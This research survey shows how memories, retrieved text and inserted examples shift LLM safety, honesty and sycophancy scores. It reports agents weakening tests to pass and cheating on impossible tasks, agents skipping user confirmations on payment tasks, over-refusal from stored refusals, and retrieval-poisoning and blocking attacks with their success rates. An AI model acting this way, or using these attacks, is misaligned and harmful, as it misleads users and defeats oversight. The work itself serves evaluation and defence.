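To test whether longer prompts explained the rise in attack success, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and padded the system instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART was 37% without memory, 51% with memories from the growing store and 38% with padding. Claude's rates were 17%, 22% and 17%. Across five models and two benchmarks, memories raised the rate by 2.6 to 16 points, while padding changed it by at most 3.3 points in either direction.

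That is good evidence that prompt length doesn't explain the effect. Length alone also made little difference in the experiments with short retrieved documents. It is weaker evidence that the lessons themselves are responsible, because the memory block in the published examples opens with a request to discuss each item "and then take action", which the padded prompt lacks. A cleaner control would keep that line and fill the block with irrelevant lessons.

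### Storing refusals as well

A deployed agent will sometimes receive harmful requests, and its memory will then record how it responded. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks in addition to the harmless ones and controlled by hand which outcomes entered the memory. Attack success kept rising when the memory held only successful executions of the harmful tasks, but most of the rise disappeared when it held refusals, either alone or mixed with executions.

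The refusals also reduced GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as over-refusal. They measured task success, so some of the drop might instead come from refusals displacing more useful lessons. A store of refusals for similar requests, which Chen, Wei and colleagues proposed as a defence, could also reduce success on harmless tasks.

The experiment also suggests that small early differences could grow. An agent that refuses its first harmful requests would store those refusals and become more cautious, and early compliance would have the opposite effect. The researchers did not observe this, because they chose the mixture of stored records themselves.

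### A coding agent's own strategies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a much larger drop in refusals. Their agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and built a memory of strategies from its attempts. They then sent it 160 requests for malware. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

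The refusal rate fell by 45 points, but attack success rose by only 20. The 25-point gap comes from cases in which the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Most of these probably received the judge's grades for irrelevant or half-finished code.

This agent received the same stored strategies with every malware request instead of retrieving them, so by the definition used here, the test compared two fixed prompts. Both prompts told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, but the second also said that it could learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. The 45-point difference can't be credited to the memory alone without testing a version that keeps this wording and leaves out the strategies.

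The way the memories were framed clearly had some influence. When Shao and colleagues told the model that the memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%. This recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

### Copying shortcuts that earned good feedback

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from success. If a customer service agent gets high ratings whenever it issues refunds, it may start offering them to people who haven't asked. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included six past experiences, three successful and three failed, that together showed a shortcut doing well. In one case, a medical agent whose past experiences favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

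With memory, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models did so without memory. All seven would therefore have scored perfectly on a test with an empty memory.

But the researchers wrote these memories by hand. The service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and gave the agent each action's past success rate. The test shows what a model does when its memory favours a shortcut this clearly, but not how often a real memory would come to do so. To study that, Shao and colleagues also ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds with ratings from another model. The agent behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to refund widely, at around round 60. This was a single run, and each check used ten questions.

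Stronger evidence comes from memories that agents wrote themselves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small programs that worked correctly but failed an outdated test. The correct fix was to update the test, and the agents often recorded this as a procedure. In a new session, the agents faced 50 opposite cases, where the test correctly failed because a security check or similar safeguard was broken. The table shows how often the agents changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

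| Model | No memory | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

A single harmless session changed both Sonnet models. Opus 4.7 seemed unaffected after one session but failed most of the time after five. The swings in Opus 4.8's results may be partly due to chance, because each figure is based on only six separately written sets of notes. Fable 5 barely changed, but a safety classifier ended 39% of its sessions that included notes, and Liang and colleagues counted those as safe. When they excluded them, Fable 5's failure rate after ten sessions was 8.7%.

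The same notes also affected cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass them only by cheating. Without memory, the two Sonnet and two Opus models cheated at rates between 28% and 30%. With notes, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 4 percentage points and Opus 4.8's by 45, from 29% to 74%. Opus 4.8's rate rose partly because it finished more runs within the message limit, but its rate among finished runs also rose, from 60% to 95%. Fable 5's rate went from 18% to 19%.

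A buyer who compared the Sonnet and Opus models with empty memories would have found nothing to choose between them.

### Notes that are broader than the instruction

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents recorded this preference and later faced high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, in which something was visibly wrong. Acting without checking with the user counted as unsafe. The table covers 100 tasks from everyday life.

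| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier session | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Of the five models, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate without memory and by far the highest with its own notes. The ranking without memory did not hold when the models used notes, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' results on BrowserART, where the ranking transferred.

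For three of the models, the note led to unsafe actions much more often than the full transcript did. The transcript shows that the user was talking about a to-do file, but a note can omit that detail. Judges rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction they were based on. Writing narrower notes might not solve the problem, because relatively narrow notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

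A user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may well want a lasting change, but the notes also led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to skip optional checks that they could have run without involving the user, which nobody had asked them to do.

### MemEvoBench with and without memory

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark for agent memories that contain misleading items. It has 108 question-answering cases, on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 workflow cases, in which an agent uses tools such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the memories, and people checked them. The misleading items are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or generalise too far, for example from one person who cured a headache with coffee. Each case has three rounds of related queries, and the agent's answers are added to its memory after each round.

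The benchmark includes a test without memory, which separates the effect of the memories from the difficulty of the questions. The table gives the share of unsafe responses in rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Model and task type | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27.3%, 32.3%, 21.2% | 67.0%, 55.0%, 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 50.5%, 71.7%, 66.7% | 85.2%, 91.7%, 89.8% |
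| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 42.6%, 61.1%, 64.8% | 84.2%, 80.5%, 79.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, workflows | 78.3%, 83.1%, 89.2% | 77.1%, 86.9%, 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, workflows | 77.1%, 84.3%, 88.0% | 78.3%, 80.7%, 84.3% |

Misleading memories made all three models much less safe on the questions but made almost no difference on the workflows. The tool outputs in the workflows already contain private details or misleading prompts, and the models mishandled them with or without a memory. The high workflow rates are therefore not evidence of harm from memory. Their rise from round to round isn't either. Qwen3-32B's rate climbed by 11 points with no memory, so the later queries must be harder.

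Feedback had a clearer effect. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Across the nine models tested, the average unsafe rate on questions was 76.2% in the first round with or without this feedback. By the third round it was 85.5% with feedback and 75.2% without.

A safety prompt lowered Gemini's first-round rate on questions from 67% to 46%. Giving it web search and a tool for correcting its memories lowered the rate to 19%, which is below its rate without memory. The search probably accounts for some of the drop, because it gave the model information it lacked in the test without memory.

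### Does the risk keep rising with use?

If an agent commits more violations in its sixth month than in its first, the cause may be a change in its work rather than its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron as the energy company approached collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory.

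They then separated the two causes. Every 200 interactions in a stream of messages, they froze the memory built so far and tested it on the same 40 messages, without storing them. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the response was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved item. In a typical case, an assistant at a medical practice put one patient's details into a reply to another.

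On two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, the rate generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% in designs that searched the whole history, and usually stayed between 10% and 20% in a design that favoured recent items. Shuffling the interactions left most of the upward trend in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the test messages came from a set on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen messages showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also ignores cases in which memory made a response safer, so it doesn't estimate R_t − R_0, which would offset those cases against the ones in which memory made a response less safe.

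Zhao and colleagues tested their growing memories every 10 or 20 tasks. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% on Agent-SafetyBench. With 657 test cases, a three-point change is close to what chance could produce, so the run is better evidence that safety doesn't recover than that it keeps falling. The timing of any decline seems to depend on the model and the type of memory, so testing the memory at several stages of growth is better than testing it once later on.

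### How closely do these memories resemble real ones?

None of these experiments used the memory of a deployed agent with real users. They differ in how close they come.

| Experiment | Source of the memory | How it reached the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's work on simulated tasks | Retrieved for each step |
| Shao and colleagues, coding | The agent's work on real software bugs | The same text every time |
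| Shao and colleagues, shortcuts | Written by the researchers | Six chosen items per case |
| Liang and colleagues | The agent's notes on scripted sessions | Loaded automatically in full |
| Xie and colleagues | Written by a model to mislead | A prepared pool for each case |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, office assistants | Synthetic messages and real email | Retrieved by eight different designs |

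Hand-written memories probably make the danger look greater than it is. Every item in them is relevant to the test question and points to a clear conclusion. A real memory store also holds irrelevant, contradictory and badly written items, and the retriever may not find the harmful ones.

The memories in Zhao and colleagues' work are more natural, but they come from benchmarks in which the goal is always to finish the task. A real assistant's history also includes cancelled orders, clarifying questions and withdrawn requests, which might weaken the bias towards acting. The household prompt also already encouraged action, because it instructed the agent to try the task even if it lacked the necessary items.

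Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much realism matters. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues moved from synthetic messages to real Enron email, the rates of memory-induced violations fell, but they still rose with the size of the memory, and the designs ranked in the same order. Xie and colleagues replaced their simple store with A-MEM, a published memory system that organises and updates its own items. Qwen3-32B's first-round unsafe rate rose from 85.2% to 91.7% on questions and fell from 77.1% to 60.2% on workflows. Changing the memory software, with the same model and test cases, can therefore make an agent safer on one type of task and less safe on another.

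## Whether honesty scores hold when the examples change

Suppose an assistant tells an investor that a company's profits rose last year. If profits fell, the answer is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if the assistant believed they hadn't risen. If the assistant's documents cover only the first half of the year, it should have said that they don't show whether profits rose for the full year. A model can do well on one of these three counts and badly on another, and inserted text can affect each differently.

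### Truthfulness, honesty and abstention

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, measured truthfulness with 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that always answered "no comment" would therefore score 100%, so they also measured how informative the answers were. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

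Even this benchmark used demonstrations, since its default prompt put the same trivia questions and answers, on other topics, before every test question. Different prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably, but not the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The prompts therefore seem to have mainly changed how often the model gave a definite answer. Lin and colleagues suspected that models shown examples from the benchmark would score higher than their real-world truthfulness justified.

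*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions about a fact. A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, and the test records a lie if the model's statement contradicts its belief. Ten leading models of the time lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

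MASK leaves out prompts that present new evidence, because these could change a model's belief instead of tempting it to lie. That makes sense for a test of lying, but new evidence is exactly what a retriever supplies. In a retrieval system, both the statement S and the belief B depend on the context c as well as the query q, so a lie is a case where

S(q, c) ≠ B(q, c)

If a retrieved report leads the model to believe, wrongly, that profits rose, the model is honest when it repeats the claim, even though the claim is false. A tester who asked the model what it believed without showing it the report would wrongly record a lie. The neutral questions used to measure the model's beliefs therefore need to include the same documents as the pressure prompt.

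Abstention means saying that the evidence is insufficient, which is different from refusing a harmful request. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention by giving models flawed documents and instructing them either to answer or to return a code for why they can't. Each question comes with its own documents, but no retriever chooses them.

There is much less evidence on how context affects honesty than on how it affects refusal. To test refusal, several teams have sent the same harmful requests to the same models with and without retrieved documents, but the main honesty benchmarks do not include that comparison. The evidence on honesty comes from a few experiments with earlier answers or unhelpful documents in the prompt, and from some recent work on assistants that remember their users.

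### Traits that stay constant and traits that mirror the context

A fixed-prompt honesty score is useful for a changing prompt only if the examples in the prompt don't affect honesty much. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give this condition a precise form. They divide a conversation into blocks of questions and score each block, for instance by the share of truthful answers. A trait is stationary if the scores have the same distribution in every block, whatever came before. It is reflective if the expected score of the next block equals the score of an earlier one:

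E(s | conversation so far) = sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of the earlier block and s is the score of the new one. If 30% of the answers in the earlier block were true, a model with reflective truthfulness would get about 30% of the new answers right.

Ward and colleagues filled the context with ten answered TruthfulQA questions, varying how many of the answers were true, then had the model choose between a true and a false answer to further questions. The average truthfulness of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older davinci model barely changed, but GPT-4's scores varied much more when most of the earlier answers were false. GPT-4 also began to imitate untruthful contexts when they were longer, while the weaker models did not. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

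An invented example shows why the spread matters. One model has an 80% chance of answering each question truthfully in every conversation. Another always answers truthfully in half of its conversations and has a 60% chance per question in the other half. Both average 80%. In a conversation of ten questions, the first model gives four or more false answers 12% of the time and the second 31% of the time. In general, the variance of the score is

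Var(s) = p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)τ²

where p is the average rate, k is the number of questions in a conversation and τ² is the variance of the underlying rate between conversations. The first term is ordinary chance. The second is zero for the steady model and more than twice the size of the first for the other one. In a system that picks new examples for every query, τ² would include the effect of that choice, and an evaluator who reports only the mean discards it.

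Ward and colleagues ran the same test for harmfulness, and GPT-4's scores stayed about the same whatever the earlier answers were. A context can therefore change one of a model's traits without changing another, so a refusal rate that stays stable when the examples change doesn't guarantee that truthfulness will too.

All three models are now obsolete. If mirroring requires capability, newer models could be more prone to it, but their training may counteract it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, eight demonstrations of false beliefs had no visible effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, but those tests measured harmful advice on unrelated questions, not false statements.

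### Truthful examples and ordinary chat

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests truthful examples on models that avoid certain facts. Chinese models such as Qwen3 often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly. They can also recognise many of their own false answers as false when a prompt attributes them to another model. The falsehoods are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance, which makes these models a natural test of honesty.

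GPT-5.2 generated questions on 12 censored subjects, and the researchers selected 100 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately. They set ten aside for tuning, used the other 90 as the test, and had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100. They call this rating an honesty score, but it measures the answer's accuracy and completeness, not whether it matches the model's belief. Before each question, they inserted 16 TruthfulQA questions with truthful answers the same model had written earlier, drawing a new random set for every response.

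The examples clearly raised the scores of both Qwen3 models. They also raised the scores of three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored below 30 without examples. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make the model more likely to answer a sensitive one.

The researchers varied the number of examples on only one model, Qwen3-32B. Its score was highest with 16 examples and began to fall at 32. They had expected the score to keep rising with more examples, as compliance does in many-shot jailbreaking. They tuned their methods on only ten questions, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

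The truthfulness of the examples explained only part of the gain. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced the truthful examples with random chat exchanges, the score still rose notably. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from having earlier conversation in the context, and suggest that the models may "forget" their censorship training in longer conversations. A tester who tried only truthful examples might have attributed the whole gain to their truthfulness.

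However, the assistant in random chat usually answers what the user asks, so the model may have been copying a habit of answering. Replacing the chat with meaningless text of the same length would help to separate this effect from that of a longer prompt.

If either explanation is right, a product that inserts past conversations could answer questions on suppressed subjects differently from the model alone, even if none of those conversations is about honesty. In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, long filler made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. If earlier conversation weakens trained avoidance in general, it could make a model more willing to share both censored facts and dangerous ones, which would improve its honesty score but worsen its safety score. Casademunt and colleagues tested only the effect on censored facts.

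### Documents that don't support an answer

Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench by taking questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text and having language models introduce flaws in 176 ways. In one case, they added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to a passage about the British one and asked when "the company" took control of India. Some flaws are mild enough that the tested model should still answer. The benchmark has 1,600 items with a single document and 1,506 with several.

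The evaluation covered more than 30 models, nine of which appear in the main results for several documents. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score for correctly declining, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

These scores count a response as correct only if it gives the right reason for declining. A model that says information is missing when the documents contradict each other gets no credit, even though it has avoided misleading the user. The table shows the two kinds of failure separately, averaged across models.

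| Flaw | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, several documents | Declined for the right reason, one document | Declined for the right reason, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | 50.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 37.9% |
| Contradictory facts | 12.3% | 44.2% | 82.7% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% | 88.1% | 28.7% |
| False premise in the question | 4.3% | 11.9% | 53.2% | 53.3% |
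| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 52.8% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% | 26.1% |

With one document, models declined 94% of the questions for which the text had the wrong level of detail, but they nearly always gave the wrong reason. That mistake would do users little harm. With several documents, they answered more than half of these questions, so the low scores there reflect failures to decline as well as wrong reasons.

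Models also declined 45.9% of answerable questions with several documents, compared with 34.3% with one. More caution would not fix both problems. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined, but it declined over 60% of the answerable questions.

The two sets come from different collections of questions, so the number of documents may not be the only cause of the gap. Muhamed and colleagues also note that flaws introduced by software may differ from the errors in real files. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date. Still, the drop for Claude 4 Sonnet is a reason not to use a single-document score to predict abstention in a system that retrieves five or ten passages.

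When a retriever finds nothing useful, a model may abstain too often. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters by giving them ten documents that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The models then declined many questions that they could answer correctly from memory.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy on the questions they did answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question, took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence f, and calculated the Brier score:

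Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions and oᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. On English questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. A closed-book test like Anthropic's would give only the first of these figures, while a deployed system would move between the other two as its searches succeed or fail.

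### Assistants that remember what the user believes

Agents can copy shortcuts from their memories and can also adopt a user's mistakes. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, normally occurs when the user states an opinion in the current conversation. If the agent has a memory, an opinion from months ago can influence its answer to a neutral question.

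*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, the memory might say that the user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model would then be asked whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The other two models in this test also became less accurate.

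Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, let each system select what to store, and then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the subject. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model picked the user's wrong option after answering correctly without any context. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

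| What the prompt contained | Accuracy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy, moral questions | Sycophancy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |

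Without context, GPT-5.2 did better on the moral questions than on the scientific ones, but with memories it did worse on the moral questions. Testing it only without memory would therefore have identified the wrong weakness. The difference between models also depended on the context: Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 1.6% with the full conversation, less than a third of GPT-5.2's, but 40.2% with Mem0, almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

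The moral results need some caution because a model might reasonably consider a user's values when answering a moral question, but not a user's beliefs about chemistry when answering a chemistry question. The researchers used moral questions on which most people agree, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The small effect on science questions may depend on how well the model knew the answers. GPT-5.2 got 88% of them right unaided, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 56% in Xiang and colleagues' test and was easier to mislead.

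Length can't explain the effect, because Mem0 added only 47 tokens on average to the moral questions. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way the systems extract memories, which tends to keep short statements of what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. Zep's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 15.7% when the assistant had argued against the user's view, compared with 24.8% when the assistant had supported it. Mem0's rate was nearly the same in both cases, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after the assistant had argued against the view.

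Sycophancy also depended on how the prompt presented the context, as the results did for harmful demonstrations and documents. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate with stored memories was 31.2% under the usual memory prompt and 20.0% when the prompt presented them as chat history. With the full conversation, the rate was 21.4% when the prompt presented it as memories and 12.6% with minimal framing.

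Accurate memories had the opposite effect. When the user had been right, the memory systems corrected most of the models' wrong answers to moral questions and around 40% of their wrong answers to scientific questions. A store of mostly correct beliefs could therefore raise overall accuracy while making some errors more likely.

Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8% when summaries that kept both sides of the conversation replaced Mem0's memories. Accuracy on a separate test of recall did not fall. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5%.

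*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest sycophancy rates, with a median failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused sycophancy, and counted a case as a failure if any of three responses was sycophantic, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real assistants fail. GPT-5.2 failed on 36.0% of the cases at the first attempt and 59.0% within three attempts.

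The controls are more informative than the headline rate because they show that the match between memory and question matters a great deal, as it did with retrieved documents. Without memories, five models had an average failure rate of about 30%. With memories from unrelated cases, failure rates were 6% to 42%, compared with 59% to 100% with the original memories on the same kind of sample.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a stricter retriever. Raising the minimum similarity between memory and question from 0% to 60% reduced the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%. But the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the retriever no longer supplied that memory. Having another model choose the memories left sycophancy almost unchanged.

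## What planted text in a retrieval store does to safety results

Retrieval poisoning means planting text in a store so that the retriever selects it and it changes the system's answers. A restaurant owner might plant text that makes an assistant overlook bad reviews when summarising them, and a swindler might plant a false phone number for a bank. A fixed-prompt evaluation can't measure this risk because it has no store to plant text in.

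### Who can plant text, and what has to go right

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attacker who can add documents to a store and edit them later, but can't see or change anyone else's. Many stores allow this because they draw on web pages, reviews, social media or customer feedback. The attacker can also ask the system questions and read its answers, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses or how many documents it fetches. The attacker knows the exact wording of the targeted question. Knowing the wording is realistic for a product that fills in standard questionnaires, but less so for open-ended chat.

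An attack succeeds only if the retriever ranks the planted text among its top k results and the text then changes the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

The first factor depends on the store and the retriever, and the second depends mainly on the model, the template and the other documents in the prompt. In the earlier notation, planting text changes P(c|q), the probability of each context, but not h(q, c), the model's response to a given context.

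Suppose, as an invented example, that the retriever selects a planted text for 80% of the targeted questions, and the text changes the answer half the time it is retrieved. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time. If a better retriever selects the text for only 10% of the questions, success falls to 5%, although the model is just as easy to mislead. A system that always retrieved the text but changed its answer only 5% of the time would get the same score. If an attacker then found a way to get the text retrieved for every question, the attack would succeed 50% of the time on the system with the better retriever and still only 5% of the time on the other.

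Planted text can also do damage by displacing genuine text. If a system fetches five passages and two are planted, only three can be genuine. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this loss of evidence separately from how the model uses the passages it receives.

### False answers

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that plants texts in a retrieval store to make the model give a false answer to a chosen question. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

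In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack on 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Their system fetched five passages per question. The table shows how many of the 100 answers contained the attacker's false answer.

| Model | Nothing planted | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
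| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19 | 80 | 100 |

The much larger Llama model was barely more resistant than the small one. The false answer sometimes appears without any attack (first column), so one planted passage added 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3-8B.

Even 43 is probably too high, because a search for the attacker's words also counts answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it. With one planted passage, GPT-4o-mini judged that Llama-3-8B had endorsed the claim in 35 answers and was unsure about nine others.

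Newer models remain vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on 15 poisoning scenarios. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of them on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. Sonnet committed safety violations in only 6.7% of scenarios, however, compared with at least 33% for GPT-5.3, which reverses their ranking. The gap in attack success between these two models is only two scenarios.

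These rates also depend heavily on the retrieval software. Many products split documents into short chunks and use a reranker, a second model that rescores the retriever's results and keeps the best. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The attack succeeded 88.2% of the time with a plain retriever and 13.25% of the time with chunking and reranking. The success rates of two later attacks fell from above 90% to 15% and 32%. Most of the drop probably comes from the first factor in the formula, although chunking can also cut a planted text into less persuasive pieces.

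The drop offers little lasting protection. Nie and colleagues designed an attack with chunking and reranking in mind, and it succeeded about 92% of the time in the full pipeline. Their attacker had open models similar to the ones in the target system, while Shafran and colleagues assume less access. Still, all four attacks succeeded between 88% and 94% of the time in the plain-retriever test, so those results could not be used to predict which one would keep working in a realistic product.

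### Altered demonstrations

An attacker who can't plant a false document may be able to tamper with worked examples. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small changes to the words and letters in these examples and left the test question alone. When LLaMA-7B, an early open model, sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, it misclassified 59.39% of the entries it had previously got right with one altered example, and 97.72% with eight.

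| Demonstrations | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 1.8% |

More demonstrations improved ordinary accuracy and made the attack stronger. However, the attacker could alter every demonstration, so a longer list also gave the attacker more text to alter. The attack did not require knowing the test question, since demonstrations prepared on other entries still had a success rate of 72.32%.

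*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack in which the attacker is the model's publisher and has full access to its internals. The attack added a few words to each demonstration to make the model label every film review positive. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 81% of the negative reviews in one collection with eight clean demonstrations, and none with eight altered ones. With two demonstrations, the attack reduced the model's accuracy only from 86.0% to 73.4%.

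Adding clean demonstrations undid part of the damage. In one test on an older model, OPT-6.7B, the attack cut accuracy on negative reviews from 93.8% to 2%, and adding clean demonstrations raised it to 56%. A retriever that happens to mix altered and clean demonstrations might therefore weaken the attack.

Both teams put the altered demonstrations straight into the prompt, which fixed the retrieval probability at 1, so their figures measure only the effect of the demonstrations once they are in the prompt. They also measure classification accuracy, which is a poor guide to how altered demonstrations would affect refusal.

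### Refusals and empty answers to harmless questions

Blocking attacks stop a system from answering harmless questions. For someone who wants to hide bad reviews, a refusal is better than a false answer in one respect, because nobody can fact-check a refusal. Shafran and colleagues needed only one planted document per question. The retriever selected the document for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions. The system then said it lacked information or that an answer would be unsafe.

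*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more restricted attacker, who never queries the target system and prepares the text on a substitute. The paper compares blocking attacks on nine models. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for an old model and a recent one. MutedRAG is an earlier attack that relies on explicit instructions. The last column shows success rates with a filter that removes suspected prompt injections.

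| Planted text | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions (MutedRAG) | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Machine-optimised wording (Shafran and colleagues) | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Made-up evidence (PoisonedRAG) | 45.6% | 42.8% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.2 ignores most planted instructions, but made-up evidence blocks it nearly as easily as it blocks Llama-3-8B. A tester who tried only MutedRAG would conclude that GPT-5.2 was about 13 times as robust as Llama-3-8B. Li, Wang and colleagues' own attack uses neither instructions nor strange wording. After filtering, its success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average for the best earlier attack in each setting.

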